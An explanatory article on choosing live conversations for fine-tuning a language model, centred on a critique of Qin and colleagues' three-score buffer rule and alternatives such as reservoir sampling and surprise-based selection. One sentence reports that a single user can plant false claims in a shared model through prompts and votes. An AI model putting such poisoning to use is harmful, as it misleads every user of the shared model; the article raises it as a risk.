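# Learning from users' corrections: choosing live conversations for a small fine-tuning buffer

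## How a conversation becomes training data

A language model computes its answers from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers usually fix the weights before release, so later conversations don't change them. A user can correct an answer today and see the same mistake in a new conversation tomorrow. Learning from users' corrections means taking some of the model's own conversations, working out what the answers should have been, and fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on the result. This training is fairly routine by now, but choosing what to train on is harder because users are often silent, vague or polite about a bad answer, and are sometimes wrong themselves.

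*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that predates today's assistants. It gathered new training examples from its own conversations and asked for help when the other person seemed dissatisfied. *Enabling On-Device Large Language Model Personalization with Self-Supervised Data Selection and Synthesis* (Qin, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for a model on the user's own device, which could store only a small selection of conversations. By 2026, commercial services were also training models on live use. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) contrasts the usual practice, which it calls "train-then-fix", with Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and updates every one and a half to two hours. Cursor also retrains its coding agent, Composer, on live use, and *Improving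 Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours.

### One exchange, from question to changed weights

Suppose a tenant in Leeds asks the assistant on her phone to write to her landlord that an engineer will service the boiler on 03/04 and that someone must let him in. The model writes a polite note that gives the date as "March 4". She replies that the date is 3 April and that the note should sound friendlier, and she also asks how to bleed a radiator.

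Her request and the model's answer make up one *exchange*, the unit the system keeps or discards. (Qin and colleagues call it a "dialogue set".) Her reply belongs to the next exchange but contains nearly all the evidence about the previous one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each interaction as a triple (x, y, o), in which x is the conversation up to and including the request, y is the model's answer and o is the user's next message. If she had put the phone away without replying, there would be no o, and the system would have only her silence as evidence.

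Her reply counts as *implicit feedback*, even though she names the error outright, because she volunteered it in the course of the conversation. *Explicit feedback* comes through a control, such as a thumbs-down button, or in reply to a question from the system. It is easier to interpret but very rare. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) counted 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant, compared with 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a request and 4,773 in which the user rephrased one. They found the repeats and rephrasings by matching similar wording and then checking the matches with a language model. Those totals depend on the matching rule, but even considerable error would leave them far more common than dislikes. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that software developers rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns with a coding assistant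 called Cider Chat, or 0.6%.

The tenant's message mixes three things, which should not all affect the weights in the same way. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a message by comparing each with the original task. If every fully valid answer must satisfy a remark, the model should learn it as default behaviour. The right date is an example, since a note with the wrong date fails whatever its tone. If only some valid answers would satisfy the remark, as with the wish for a friendlier note, the model should apply it only under suitable conditions. The radiator question is a separate request and gives no direction for improving the note.

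The system then decides whether to store the exchange in the *buffer*, a small fixed-size store that holds exchanges until the next round of fine-tuning. When the buffer is full, a *replacement rule* determines whether a new exchange is added and which stored one it replaces. Qin and colleagues allot 22 kilobytes to each exchange, enough for about a thousand tokens (the word pieces in which a model handles text), a topic, and a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises the meaning. In their main comparison, the buffer holds 128 exchanges, or 2.8 megabytes, and they fine-tune after every 800 exchanges. At most 16% of the first 800 can therefore still be in the buffer when training begins.

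The *acceptance rule*, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides which answers in the buffer are fit to imitate. Suppose the tenant had written "thanks for trying, I'll do it myself". A careless rule would treat the thanks as approval and add the note dated March 4 to the training data as an example of good work. Such a *false accept* does more harm than a missed opportunity. Kongsilp (2026) points out in *Learning through Discernment* that a model trained on a failed attempt learns to repeat the failure.

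If the rule correctly marks the note as a failure, the system still needs a better note. It can ask the user, as Qin and colleagues do, whether the response was acceptable and, if not, what the ideal response would have been. It can also give the user's remark back to the model and have it revise its own answer, as Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) do in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*. A rewrite spares the user the effort of answering questions, but it may introduce errors of its own, and Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that scores below the original.

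There are two common ways to train on a corrected note. *Supervised fine-tuning* raises the probability of each token in the target answer, given the request. This includes the greeting and sign-off, although the tenant complained about neither. Li and colleagues raise this objection to rewritten targets in general, because the model also learns the incidental choices of whoever did the rewriting. The other way uses a *preference pair*, which contains the request and both notes, with the corrected one marked as better. Training then favours the corrected note over the original. If the two notes differ only in the date, the pair shows fairly directly that the date was the problem. Even so, a single example doesn't determine what the model will learn. It might learn that this user writes the day before the month, or merely that boilers in Leeds are serviced in April.

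Training on a small device usually leaves the original weights unchanged and updates a *LoRA adapter* (low-rank adaptation) instead. Each large weight matrix W stays frozen, and the system adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices. Training changes only B and A. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

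Kongsilp runs the complete loop in simulation with two small Qwen3 models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters). The model attempts 30 tasks a day, a judge picks the attempts worth learning from, and the system trains the adapter on them at night. The next day's exchanges therefore depend partly on the previous night's training.

### One person's device and everyone's model

The tenant's assistant could be a small model that runs on her phone and serves only her, or a shared model in a data centre, where one set of weights serves millions of people. The loop has the same steps in both cases, but the scarce resources differ.

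Memory is the first obstacle to training on a phone. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that ordinary 16-bit training needs 16 gigabytes per billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model would need 48 gigabytes, but a typical phone in 2025 had between 4 and 16 in total. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) fine-tuned a model of that size on an iPhone 17 Pro with a peak memory use of 4.1 gigabytes. They trained only a LoRA adapter, stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each, and recomputed intermediate results instead of keeping them.

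Time and battery life still limit training on the phone. Three passes over one user's history of 405 records took 1.74 hours and 47% of a charge. A history of 987 records drained a full battery a little over halfway through. The phone also heats up and slows to about half its initial speed within about half an hour, and iOS requires the training app to stay open with the screen on. Making the adapter's tables thinner would save little time, because work in the frozen model takes about 93% of it. Attaching the adapter to fewer of the model's layers saves more, because the backward pass, which works out how the adapter should change, can stop at the first layer that has one. With only the last 18 of 36 layers adapted, a training step on 512 tokens took 60% as long, and accuracy on a movie-tagging test fell from 48.8% to 47.2%.

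Qin and colleagues make 100 passes over the buffer at each fine-tuning and add three synthetic variants of every stored exchange, so 128 slots produce as many as 51,200 training examples. At the speed that Geyko and colleagues measured, and with examples of similar length, one such round would take the phone about three days. Qin and colleagues ran their experiments on a 150-watt graphics card. Disk space is hardly a constraint on a current phone, since 10,000 exchanges at 22 kilobytes each fit in 220 megabytes. The buffer has to be small mainly because training is slow and somebody has to supply the right answers. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow training by using a separate network, trained in advance on many users, that takes a person's new interactions as input and produces an adapter in a single pass.

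The phone's one user supplies the answers, and her patience is limited. If she has 30 exchanges a day and rates them as often as the Cider Chat developers did, she will press a button about once every five or six days. A service with a million exchanges a day would collect 6,000 ratings a day at the same rate, so it can wait for feedback that no single person would give often enough.

Cursor works at a much larger scale. In each cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from use of the current version, turn users' reactions into numerical rewards, adjust all the weights, and test for regressions before the new version replaces the old. They need this much data because, by their own description, the signal is noisy and progress shows only with large batches.

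When many users share a model, there are no grounds for trusting the source of a correction. On her own phone, the tenant is the authority on how she writes dates, and if she teaches the model something false, she is the one affected. In a shared model, her remark about 03/04 would still be correct for her but wrong for a user in Chicago. Some users also mean harm, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one person with no special access can plant false claims in a shared model using only prompts and votes on answers.

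### Why a stream is harder to learn from than a dataset

Ordinary training shuffles a fixed collection of examples and draws small batches at random, so that each batch roughly resembles the whole collection. A *stream* of exchanges arrives in the order the conversations happen, and a system that cannot store the whole stream cannot shuffle it.

Neighbouring exchanges therefore resemble each other. The tenant spends an evening on the boiler, then a week on a job application. Training on a batch of only boiler messages adjusts the weights for boiler questions, and nothing in the batch helps the model keep its earlier abilities. As a rough measure of the lost information, when n examples all have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a batch of 32 is equivalent to about two independent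 examples.

Splitting conversations into triples adds to the problem, because each triple's history contains all of the previous one's. Kleine Buening and colleagues extracted around 50,000 triples from 14,000 conversations, but these amount to far fewer than 50,000 separate pieces of evidence. People also repeat questions over longer periods. For *MeanCache* (2024), 20 ChatGPT users ran a script over their own histories, which held more than 27,000 queries in all. On average, 31% of a person's queries closely resembled one that the same person had sent earlier. These near-copies take up slots in a small buffer, but repetition is also the best reason to learn from corrections, since a correction helps only if something like the original request comes up again.

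Most exchanges give a model nothing to learn from. Jin and colleagues had a language model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% were new requests. Another 26.5% were renewed attempts that carried some feedback, a broad category that includes users who only clarified what they had asked for. A further 4.8% repeated a request with nothing added, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages, so a system that simply collects corrections will fill up with a few long and troubled conversations. Signals of users' preferences can be more spread out. Xie and colleagues describe them as implicit and scattered over many interactions, in which case no single exchange looks worth keeping.

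No exchange comes with a label, meaning a reliable statement of what the right answer was. Research on personalisation often uses data that already has labels. Geyko and colleagues trained on product reviews together with the star ratings their writers had given, so users had supplied every target in advance. Their timings should also apply to training on corrected answers, but their quality results are little guide to how well that training would work. The tenant's phone has only a note with a date in it and, if she replies, a remark that someone or something must interpret. The phone also can't ask her to judge every exchange, so Qin and colleagues have the system first choose exchanges without any labels, then ask the user only about those.

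## Scoring exchanges and keeping the best in a small buffer

Qin and colleagues posted their method in November 2023 and presented it as the first framework for personalising a language model on the device that runs it. The Design Automation Conference, a yearly meeting on electronic design, accepted it for 2024. They designed the method for phones and household robots, whose owners would not want to send private conversations to a data centre for labelling. To choose exchanges without labels, it uses three scores computed from the text of each exchange, the model's internal numbers and some word lists.

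### Three scores without labels

*Entropy of embedding* (EOE) is a measure of how much information an exchange contains. The embedding is the list of numbers that the buffer stores with each exchange. Qin and colleagues read it from the model's last hidden layer while the model is answering, so it costs almost nothing extra. The score is

EOE = −Σ p(eᵢ) log p(eᵢ) / log n

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token, p(eᵢ) is a probability and n is the number of tokens. The numerator is Shannon's entropy, which is largest when all possibilities are equally likely. With four tokens at a probability of 0.25 each, the score is 1. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to 0.68. Dividing by log n should keep long exchanges from outscoring short ones merely because of their length.

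Qin and colleagues don't explain where the probabilities come from, and an embedding doesn't supply them. If p(eᵢ) were a token's share of the text, every message without a repeated token would get the maximum score of 1, including "thanks, bye". If the 4,096 numbers in the stored embedding were converted into probabilities instead, the score could go as high as log 4,096 / log n. That is 1.81 for an exchange of 100 tokens and 1.20 for one of 1,000, so short exchanges would have a clear advantage. Anyone reproducing the method has to guess how the probabilities were calculated, and the guess affects which exchanges stay in the buffer.

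The *domain specific score* (DSS) measures how far an exchange uses the vocabulary of certain subjects. The device holds m word lists, one for each subject or domain. Qin and colleagues give examples from a medical list ("dose", "pelvis") and an emotional one ("merriment", "alliance"). If T is the set of tokens in the exchange and l₁ to lₘ are the lists, then

DSS = (1/m) Σ |T ∩ lᵢ| / n

Suppose an exchange has 100 tokens, of which 12 are on the medical list, 3 on the emotional list and none on a third. Its score is (0.12 + 0.03 + 0) / 3, or 0.05. Another 100-token exchange with five words from each list also scores 0.05, so the score depends on the total share of listed words, not on whether the conversation keeps to one subject. An exchange without any listed words scores zero and can never enter a full buffer, because it can't beat a stored exchange on this score. The tenant's note about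 the boiler could easily score zero if no list covered housing. Qin and colleagues consider the lists easy to construct, but whoever constructs them decides in advance which subjects the model can learn about.

*In-domain dissimilarity* (IDD) measures how much an exchange differs from what the buffer already holds on the same subject. The program first finds the exchange's dominant domain, which is the list with which it shares the most words. It then compares the exchange's embedding E with the embeddings E₁ to E_R of the stored exchanges that have the same dominant domain:

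IDD = (1/R) Σ (1 − cos(E, Eᵢ))

The cosine of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If a new medical exchange has cosines of 0.9 and 0.6 with two stored medical exchanges, its score is (0.1 + 0.4) / 2, or 0.25.

This score should keep repeated questions from filling the buffer, but averaging the distances makes it less effective. Suppose the buffer holds ten medical exchanges, and a new exchange is a copy of one of them and has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of the other nine. The copy scores (0 + 9 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.72. A new question with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to all ten scores 0.60, so the copy is rated more novel. Using the distance to the nearest stored exchange instead would give the copy a score of zero.

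The score is also undefined when the buffer holds nothing in the new exchange's domain, because R is then zero. Setting the score to 0 in that case would keep new subjects out of a full buffer, while setting it to 1 would let them in easily. Qin and colleagues give no convention, although users often ask about new subjects. They also don't say whether a stored exchange's dissimilarity is recalculated as other exchanges enter and leave the buffer. If it isn't, an early entry keeps a score calculated when there was little to compare it with.

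### Winning on all three scores

When the buffer is full, a new exchange can replace a stored one only if it has a higher value on all three scores. If several stored exchanges qualify for replacement, it replaces one of them at random. If none do, it is discarded.

Here is an invented buffer with three slots, followed by two newcomers:

| Exchange | EOE | DSS | IDD | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
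| Stored A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Stored B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | |
| Stored C | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.40 | |
| Newcomer D | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.35 | displaces A |
| Newcomer E | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.60 | discarded |

D scores higher than A on all three measures, so it replaces A. B and C stay because D has a lower domain score than B and lower entropy than C. E has the highest entropy and dissimilarity in the table, but the rule discards it because its domain score is lower than every stored exchange's. A person comparing the three scores might well have kept it.

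With this arrangement, nobody has to decide how much entropy should count relative to dissimilarity. The scores have different scales, and somebody would have to tune the weights in a weighted sum, probably with labels. The drawback is that one low score outweighs any strength on the other two.

The rule also means that the scores in a slot can only rise, and that an exchange with one extreme score is very hard to remove. Suppose the three scores are independent, and a stored exchange has higher entropy than 99% of all exchanges but median values on the other two scores. A new exchange beats it on all three scores with a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or once in 400 exchanges. At 30 exchanges a day, that is about once every two weeks, and even then the rule might replace a different stored exchange. If the stored exchange's entropy is in the top 0.1%, the average wait is more than four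 months. An exchange is never removed if one of its scores is the highest that ever occurs.

The rule doesn't depend on how old an exchange is. If the tenant moves, an exchange containing her former landlord's name and address may stay in the buffer for months. Qin and colleagues don't empty the buffer after fine-tuning, so every later round would train the model on the old address again.

None of the three scores measures whether the answer was wrong, which is a more serious problem for a system that is supposed to learn from corrections. The note with "March 4" and the same note with "3 April" share nearly all their words, so they would get nearly the same scores. The tenant's complaint belongs to the next exchange, and the rule doesn't use it as evidence about the note. The exchange containing her complaint may not be kept either, since a brief message about a date is unlikely to contain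 many words from the lists.

Unless wrong answers tend to score high, the buffer will contain them at about the same rate as the stream. If one answer in ten is wrong, 128 slots will hold about 13 wrong answers and 115 that the user would confirm. Training on a confirmed answer may help preserve good behavior, but it teaches the model little because the model already gives that answer.

Still, the rule needs no labels and never has to revisit an exchange it has discarded. The computation for each new exchange grows in proportion to the size of the buffer. Computing the dot products with 128 stored embeddings takes at most 128 × 4,096 multiplications, or about half a million. A model with 3 billion parameters needs roughly 3 billion multiplications to produce one token, so the selection adds almost nothing to the computation a conversation already requires.

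### From the buffer to a new adapter

If the user supplies a better answer, it replaces the model's in the buffer. The model itself writes the three synthetic variants of each exchange just before fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues instruct it to produce a text with a similar meaning, then check each variant against the original because the model sometimes strays from that meaning.

The paper describes this check in two opposite ways. The overview says a variant's similarity to the original must be *above* a threshold. The detailed description says to discard a variant if its similarity is *above* a threshold, which would remove the faithful variants and keep the ones that had strayed. The overview is probably right, since the check was meant to catch straying variants.

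The check relies on ROUGE-1, which is also the only measure of answer quality that Qin and colleagues report. ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and researchers first used it to grade summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a text shares with a reference text. *StatLLM* (2025), a dataset for testing models on statistical programming, gives the formulas. For each word in the reference, one takes the smaller of its counts in the two texts, and adds these up to get the overlap. Then

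recall = overlap / words in the reference

precision = overlap / words in the answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Qin and colleagues use the F1 value, which runs from 0 to 1.

If the reference is "An engineer will service the boiler on 3 April", the wrong sentence "An engineer will service the boiler on 4 March" shares seven of its nine words, so its precision and recall are both 7/9 and its score is 0.78. The correct sentence "Somebody is coming to check your heating on 3 April" shares only "on", "3" and "April", so its precision is 3/10, its recall is 3/9 and its score is 0.32. A variant that undoes the tenant's correction could therefore pass the similarity check more easily than one that keeps the correction but words it differently. Because the variants outnumber the originals by three to one, such an error could outweigh the user's own answer in training.

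The standard setup uses the pre-trained model Llama-3B. The 128 stored exchanges and their variants make 512 training examples. Qin and colleagues train in batches of 128, so each round of 100 passes takes 400 weight updates. They train only a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the model's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 0.0003.

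On MedDialog, a collection of doctor-patient conversations, they also varied the number of synthetic variants per exchange. Quality peaked at six, and adding more only lengthened training. They chose three as a compromise between quality and training time.

### Results on six datasets

Qin and colleagues tested the method on six public datasets. ALPACA, DOLLY and OPENORCA contain instructions and questions on many subjects, while Prosocial-Dialog, Empathetic-Dialog and MedDialog each contain one kind of conversation. The researchers used a random 10% of each dataset as the stream and tested the fine-tuned model on the other 90%. For each test question, they used ROUGE-1 to compare the model's answer with the dataset's.

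Qin and colleagues compared their rule with three others, all of which received the same synthetic variants. Random replacement replaces stored exchanges with randomly chosen new ones, though they don't specify whether every exchange has an equal chance of being kept, as it would under reservoir sampling. First-in-first-out replacement always removes the oldest exchange. The k-center method comes from Sener and Savarese's *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which treats choosing images to label as a search for a small representative subset. The method chooses k examples so that every other example lies as close as possible to one of them.

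The table gives the scores with 128 slots. It also includes versions of the rule that use only one of the three scores.

| Dataset | Random | First-in-first-out | k-center | EOE only | DSS only | IDD only | All three | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPACA | 0.2457 | 0.2013 | 0.2384 | 0.2821 | 0.2726 | 0.2950 | 0.3736 | 52% |
| DOLLY | 0.2417 | 0.1976 | 0.2403 | 0.2782 | 0.2633 | 0.2247 | 0.3465 | 43% |
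| Prosocial-Dialog | 0.2375 | 0.2190 | 0.2147 | 0.2617 | 0.2441 | 0.2324 | 0.3062 | 29% |
| Empathetic-Dialog | 0.2352 | 0.1902 | 0.2098 | 0.2661 | 0.2726 | 0.2707 | 0.3260 | 39% |
| OPENORCA | 0.2286 | 0.1833 | 0.2048 | 0.2468 | 0.2362 | 0.2468 | 0.2813 | 23% |
| MedDialog | 0.2465 | 0.2074 | 0.2204 | 0.2608 | 0.2726 | 0.2931 | 0.3429 | 39% |

The full rule performs best on every dataset, beating random replacement by between 23% and 52%. Qin and colleagues put the gain at "up to 38%" in their introduction, which doesn't match their table. Random replacement beats both first-in-first-out and k-center on every dataset. They note that earlier research on images had also found random replacement hard to beat.

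Combining the scores seems to help, since using all three does 14% to 27% better than the best single score on each dataset. Dissimilarity alone does worse than random replacement on DOLLY and Prosocial-Dialog, so variety is not enough by itself. Qin and colleagues didn't test pairs of scores or a simple sum, so it isn't clear whether the gain comes from the strict requirement to win on all three.

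Careful selection beats random replacement by an average of about 36% on the three single-subject datasets and 39% on the mixed ones. Qin and colleagues chose the single-subject datasets to represent streams in which neighbouring exchanges resemble each other, where careful selection should help most. But the test data may lack that resemblance, because neighbours in a random sample from a single-subject dataset needn't be any more alike than exchanges far apart. The tenant's stream, by contrast, has long runs of exchanges on one subject.

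A further experiment on MedDialog varied the size of the buffer:

| Slots | Kilobytes | All three scores | Random | First-in-first-out | k-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 176 | 0.3040 | 0.2281 | 0.2383 | 0.2160 |
| 16 | 352 | 0.3447 | 0.2455 | 0.2304 | 0.2175 |
| 32 | 704 | 0.3353 | 0.2536 | 0.2389 | 0.2080 |
| 64 | 1,408 | 0.3353 | 0.2791 | 0.2417 | 0.2204 |
| 128 | 2,816 | 0.3940 | 0.2638 | 0.2309 | 0.2073 |
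| 256 | 5,632 | 0.3944 | 0.2748 | 0.2381 | 0.2167 |
| 512 | 11,264 | 0.4215 | 0.2834 | 0.2315 | 0.2122 |

With only eight slots, the rule scores higher than random replacement with 512. If that held up in practice, it would be a strong argument for choosing exchanges carefully, since the user would have far fewer answers to correct. The general rise in scores with buffer size is also plausible. Geyko and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning helped more as a user's history grew.

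The growing lead over random replacement is harder to explain. A buffer of 512 slots holds 64% of the first 800 exchanges, so any two rules must share at least 224 stored exchanges at the first round of training. If the buffer could hold the whole stream, the choice of rule would make no difference. The stored exchanges can diverge more in later rounds, and Qin and colleagues argue that a larger buffer has more room for good examples. But they also raised the learning rate with each increase in buffer size, from 0.00002 to 0.00014, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of buffer size.

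The learning rate may also explain why the full rule, with 128 slots on MedDialog, scores 0.3429 in the main comparison but 0.3940 in the buffer-size experiment. The first used a learning rate of 0.0003 and the second 0.00007. The difference in scores is more than half of the rule's lead over random replacement in the main comparison, and Qin and colleagues don't comment on it. The rule wins in both experiments, so its rank seems more reliable than the size of its lead.

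Some figures also repeat unexpectedly. The domain score alone gives 0.2726 on ALPACA, Empathetic-Dialog and MedDialog, and the full rule gives 0.3353 with both 32 and 64 slots. A copying error seems more likely than three unrelated datasets agreeing to four decimal places by chance. Qin and colleagues report only one figure for each setting and no variation between repeated runs, which makes the repeats hard to judge.

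### How far the results carry over to users

The experiments involved no users. Whenever a rule selected an exchange, the dataset's answer stood in for the user's correction, so every slot held a complete, carefully written target. On the tenant's phone, many slots would hold answers she had merely confirmed, and others would hold a hasty rewrite or nothing new because she had ignored the question. All the rules had the same ideal conditions, but the method's advantage could shrink if most selected exchanges needed no correction.

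The datasets don't represent individual people either. Geyko and colleagues describe training one adapter for the task on data from many people, then a second for the user on that person's own history. Qin and colleagues' test can't separate these two kinds of learning. A model that scores higher on MedDialog may have learned how the doctors in the dataset usually write, which is useful but isn't knowledge of a particular patient.

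ROUGE-1 makes the distinction even harder. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) objects that word-overlap measures depend on a single correct reference, so they can't account for a user's preferences or for several acceptable answers. Unrelated texts also score above zero because they share common words. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 11,528 questions from Reddit and compared each answer with the human reply that matched it best. The models' average ROUGE-1 scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.25. When the researchers paired the questions with answers to other questions, the average was still 0.15. Unrelated answers would usually score lower with only one reference per question, as in Qin and colleagues' test, because there is no best match to choose.

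Qin and colleagues' rule scores between 0.05 and 0.13 higher than random replacement, while the scores of Krishnappa and colleagues' five models differ by at most 0.03. A gain that large is unlikely to come from chance differences in a few words. With 128 examples, a small model is more likely to have learned to imitate the length, format and favourite phrases of the reference answers than to have become so much more knowledgeable. That could be exactly what a user needs if she wants her notes to sound a certain way, but it would do little to help her get a date right.

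*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared a related measure, ROUGE-L, with human judgements of factual correctness. ROUGE-L scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. On 200 answers to search questions, its agreement with the human judges was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for a language model used as a grader. The sample deliberately included many cases in which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. The study also found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, even when they were correct. A replacement rule that leads a model to write shorter answers could therefore score better on such a measure without making the answers more accurate.

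The results also omit the number of questions the user was asked, although sparing the user was one of the main reasons for selecting exchanges. If the system asks about every exchange that enters the buffer, filling 128 slots takes 128 questions, and each later replacement adds another. Some of the user's answers would be wasted because the exchange was replaced before training began. First-in-first-out replacement admits every exchange, so it would require a question about each of the 800 exchanges in the first round. The rules had equal storage but probably used very different amounts of human help, and the strict rule may deserve more credit on this point than the tables suggest.

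The full rule's strictness might also explain some of its lead. First-in-first-out replacement renews a 128-slot buffer more than six times between two rounds. The full rule admits fewer new exchanges as its stored scores rise, so the model trains on many of the same exchanges round after round. In Qin and colleagues' learning curves, the model's score climbs steadily under the full rule and improves very little under the others. The full rule may find better exchanges, or its more stable buffer may give the model more practice on each one. A rule that admitted exchanges at random, but equally rarely, would help distinguish these explanations, but Qin and colleagues didn't include one. Their tables also omit the model's score before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the weaker rules improved the model at all.

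Memory is a smaller concern. If each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers takes four bytes, the embedding fills about 16 of the 22 kilobytes in a slot. Random replacement doesn't need embeddings, so it could store three or four times as many exchanges in the same space. In the buffer-size experiment, though, going from 128 to 512 slots improved random replacement by only 0.02, too little to close the gap.

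A later paper, *Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning Strategies for Dynamic On-Device LLM Personalization* (Mendoza, Cruz and colleagues, 2024), reports an average of 82.7 for its own system and 77.6 for Qin and colleagues' method, but the scores are not directly comparable because each method was run on a different dataset. None of the datasets consists of conversations with a language model. The paper lists Agriculture-Vision, a dataset for analysing patterns in farmland, for Qin and colleagues' method, and a test of visual concepts for its own. The five measures are named only "Eval Metric 1" to "Eval Metric 5". One of the competing methods listed is a survey article about role-playing agents, with a score reported on a dataset for classifying land use.

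Even the averages don't match the entries. Qin and colleagues' method has four values between 70.0 and 80.5 and one of 0.88, with a printed average of 77.6. The average is 74.75 if the 0.88 is left out and 77.4 if it is read as 88%. Mendoza and colleagues' comparison is therefore no evidence for or against the three-score rule.

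## Other rules for choosing what to keep

Random replacement was the strongest alternative to Qin and colleagues' rule, so a more elaborate method is worth using only if it clearly outperforms random replacement.

### Keeping a random sample

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream of unknown length. With k slots, the program stores the first k exchanges. For each later exchange, numbered i, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to i. If the number is k or less, the new exchange replaces the one in the slot with that number. Otherwise the program discards the new exchange.

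At any moment, every exchange so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Suppose this holds after i − 1 exchanges, so that each is in the k-slot buffer with probability k/(i − 1). The new exchange enters with probability k/i. A stored exchange loses its slot only if the program draws that slot's number, so it stays with probability (i − 1)/i. Its probability of being in the buffer is now k/(i − 1) × (i − 1)/i = k/i, the same as for the new exchange. After n exchanges, each is in the buffer with probability k/n, which is 16% for 128 slots and 800 exchanges.

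The same probabilities give the expected number of admissions. The first k exchanges all enter, and each later one enters with probability k/i, so the total is

k + k/(k + 1) + k/(k + 2) + ... + k/n = k(1 + Hₙ − Hₖ)

where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. H₈₀₀ is about 7.262 and H₁₂₈ about 5.433, so the buffer admits about 128 × 2.829, or 362 exchanges. If the system asked the tenant about each exchange on admission, it would ask 362 questions and waste 234 of her answers on exchanges that lost their slots before training. Waiting until training begins would cut the number to 128, but she might then have to judge a note she last read four weeks ago.

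Random selection needs only one random number per exchange, with no embeddings or word lists. The sample is also representative, so if the tenant finds 10% of the 128 answers wrong, the share of wrong answers among all 800 is probably within about five percentage points of that. The three-score rule can't provide such an estimate because it favours certain kinds of exchange.

Repeated questions take up slots in proportion to how often she asks them. The sample also responds more and more slowly to change. After 7,200 exchanges, or eight months at 30 a day, the next 800 will fill only about 13 of the 128 slots on average. If the tenant has just moved house, most of the buffer will still concern the old one. Restarting the sample after each round of training avoids this but drops everything from earlier rounds. A simple compromise gives half the slots to a sample of the whole stream and half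 to a sample of the current round.

### Keeping what surprises the model

A model's surprise at a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the text's tokens:

s = −(1/T) Σ log p(zₜ | earlier tokens, x)

where x is the request and z₁ to z_T are the tokens of the answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 give a score of 1.39. In *SuRe*, Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) keep the highest-scoring examples, in a buffer of 2% of the data with an equal share for each task. They argue that a model forgets surprising examples more easily. Such examples also have large gradients (an example's gradient gives the direction and size of the weight change it calls for), so a few of them can stand in for many ordinary ones.

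Two earlier comparisons, one of them with language models, found that reservoir sampling worked best and selection by surprise worked poorly. Hazard and colleagues think replay has often been at a disadvantage because researchers ran it without marking where one task ended and the next began, but gave competing methods that information. When the boundaries were known, selection by surprise beat random selection. Combined with a second, slowly changing adapter, it improved on the previous best method by up to five points on a long sequence of classification tasks. The tenant's stream has no marked boundaries, so this result may not carry over to it.

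With conversations, the system must also choose which text to score. The model tends to choose likely tokens for its own answers, so "March 4" may score very low. The corrected note is more informative, but the system has it only after the tenant has replied. Even then, averaging hides a small correction. If the corrected note has 60 tokens, of which two in the date score 6 each and the rest score 0.5, the average is 0.68. A garbled text with an average of 3 would take its slot.

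Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to separate what is new about a user from what is merely odd. They compare the original model with the same model plus the user's current adapter:

S = −log(p_adap / p_base) + α log p_base

Each log p is the average log-probability per token of the user's text. The first term is high if the adapter makes the text less likely than it was under the original model, which suggests that the adapter has yet to learn it. The second term lowers the score of text that the original model finds implausible. Here are three invented cases with α = 1, the value that Kim and Kim use:

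| Text | log p_base | log p_adap | First term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| New style | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −1.7 |
| Garbled | −6.0 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −5.5 |

The garbled text has the highest first term, but the second term moves it to the bottom.

At the end of each period, the system trains the adapter on the top 30% of new interactions. It then uses the updated adapter to score these interactions and the stored items again, and keeps the 50 with the highest scores. The system never trains on the stored items again. When the user makes a request, a keyword search finds up to two similar stored items. If the match is close enough, the model calculates next-token probabilities with and without those items in the prompt, and averages the two.

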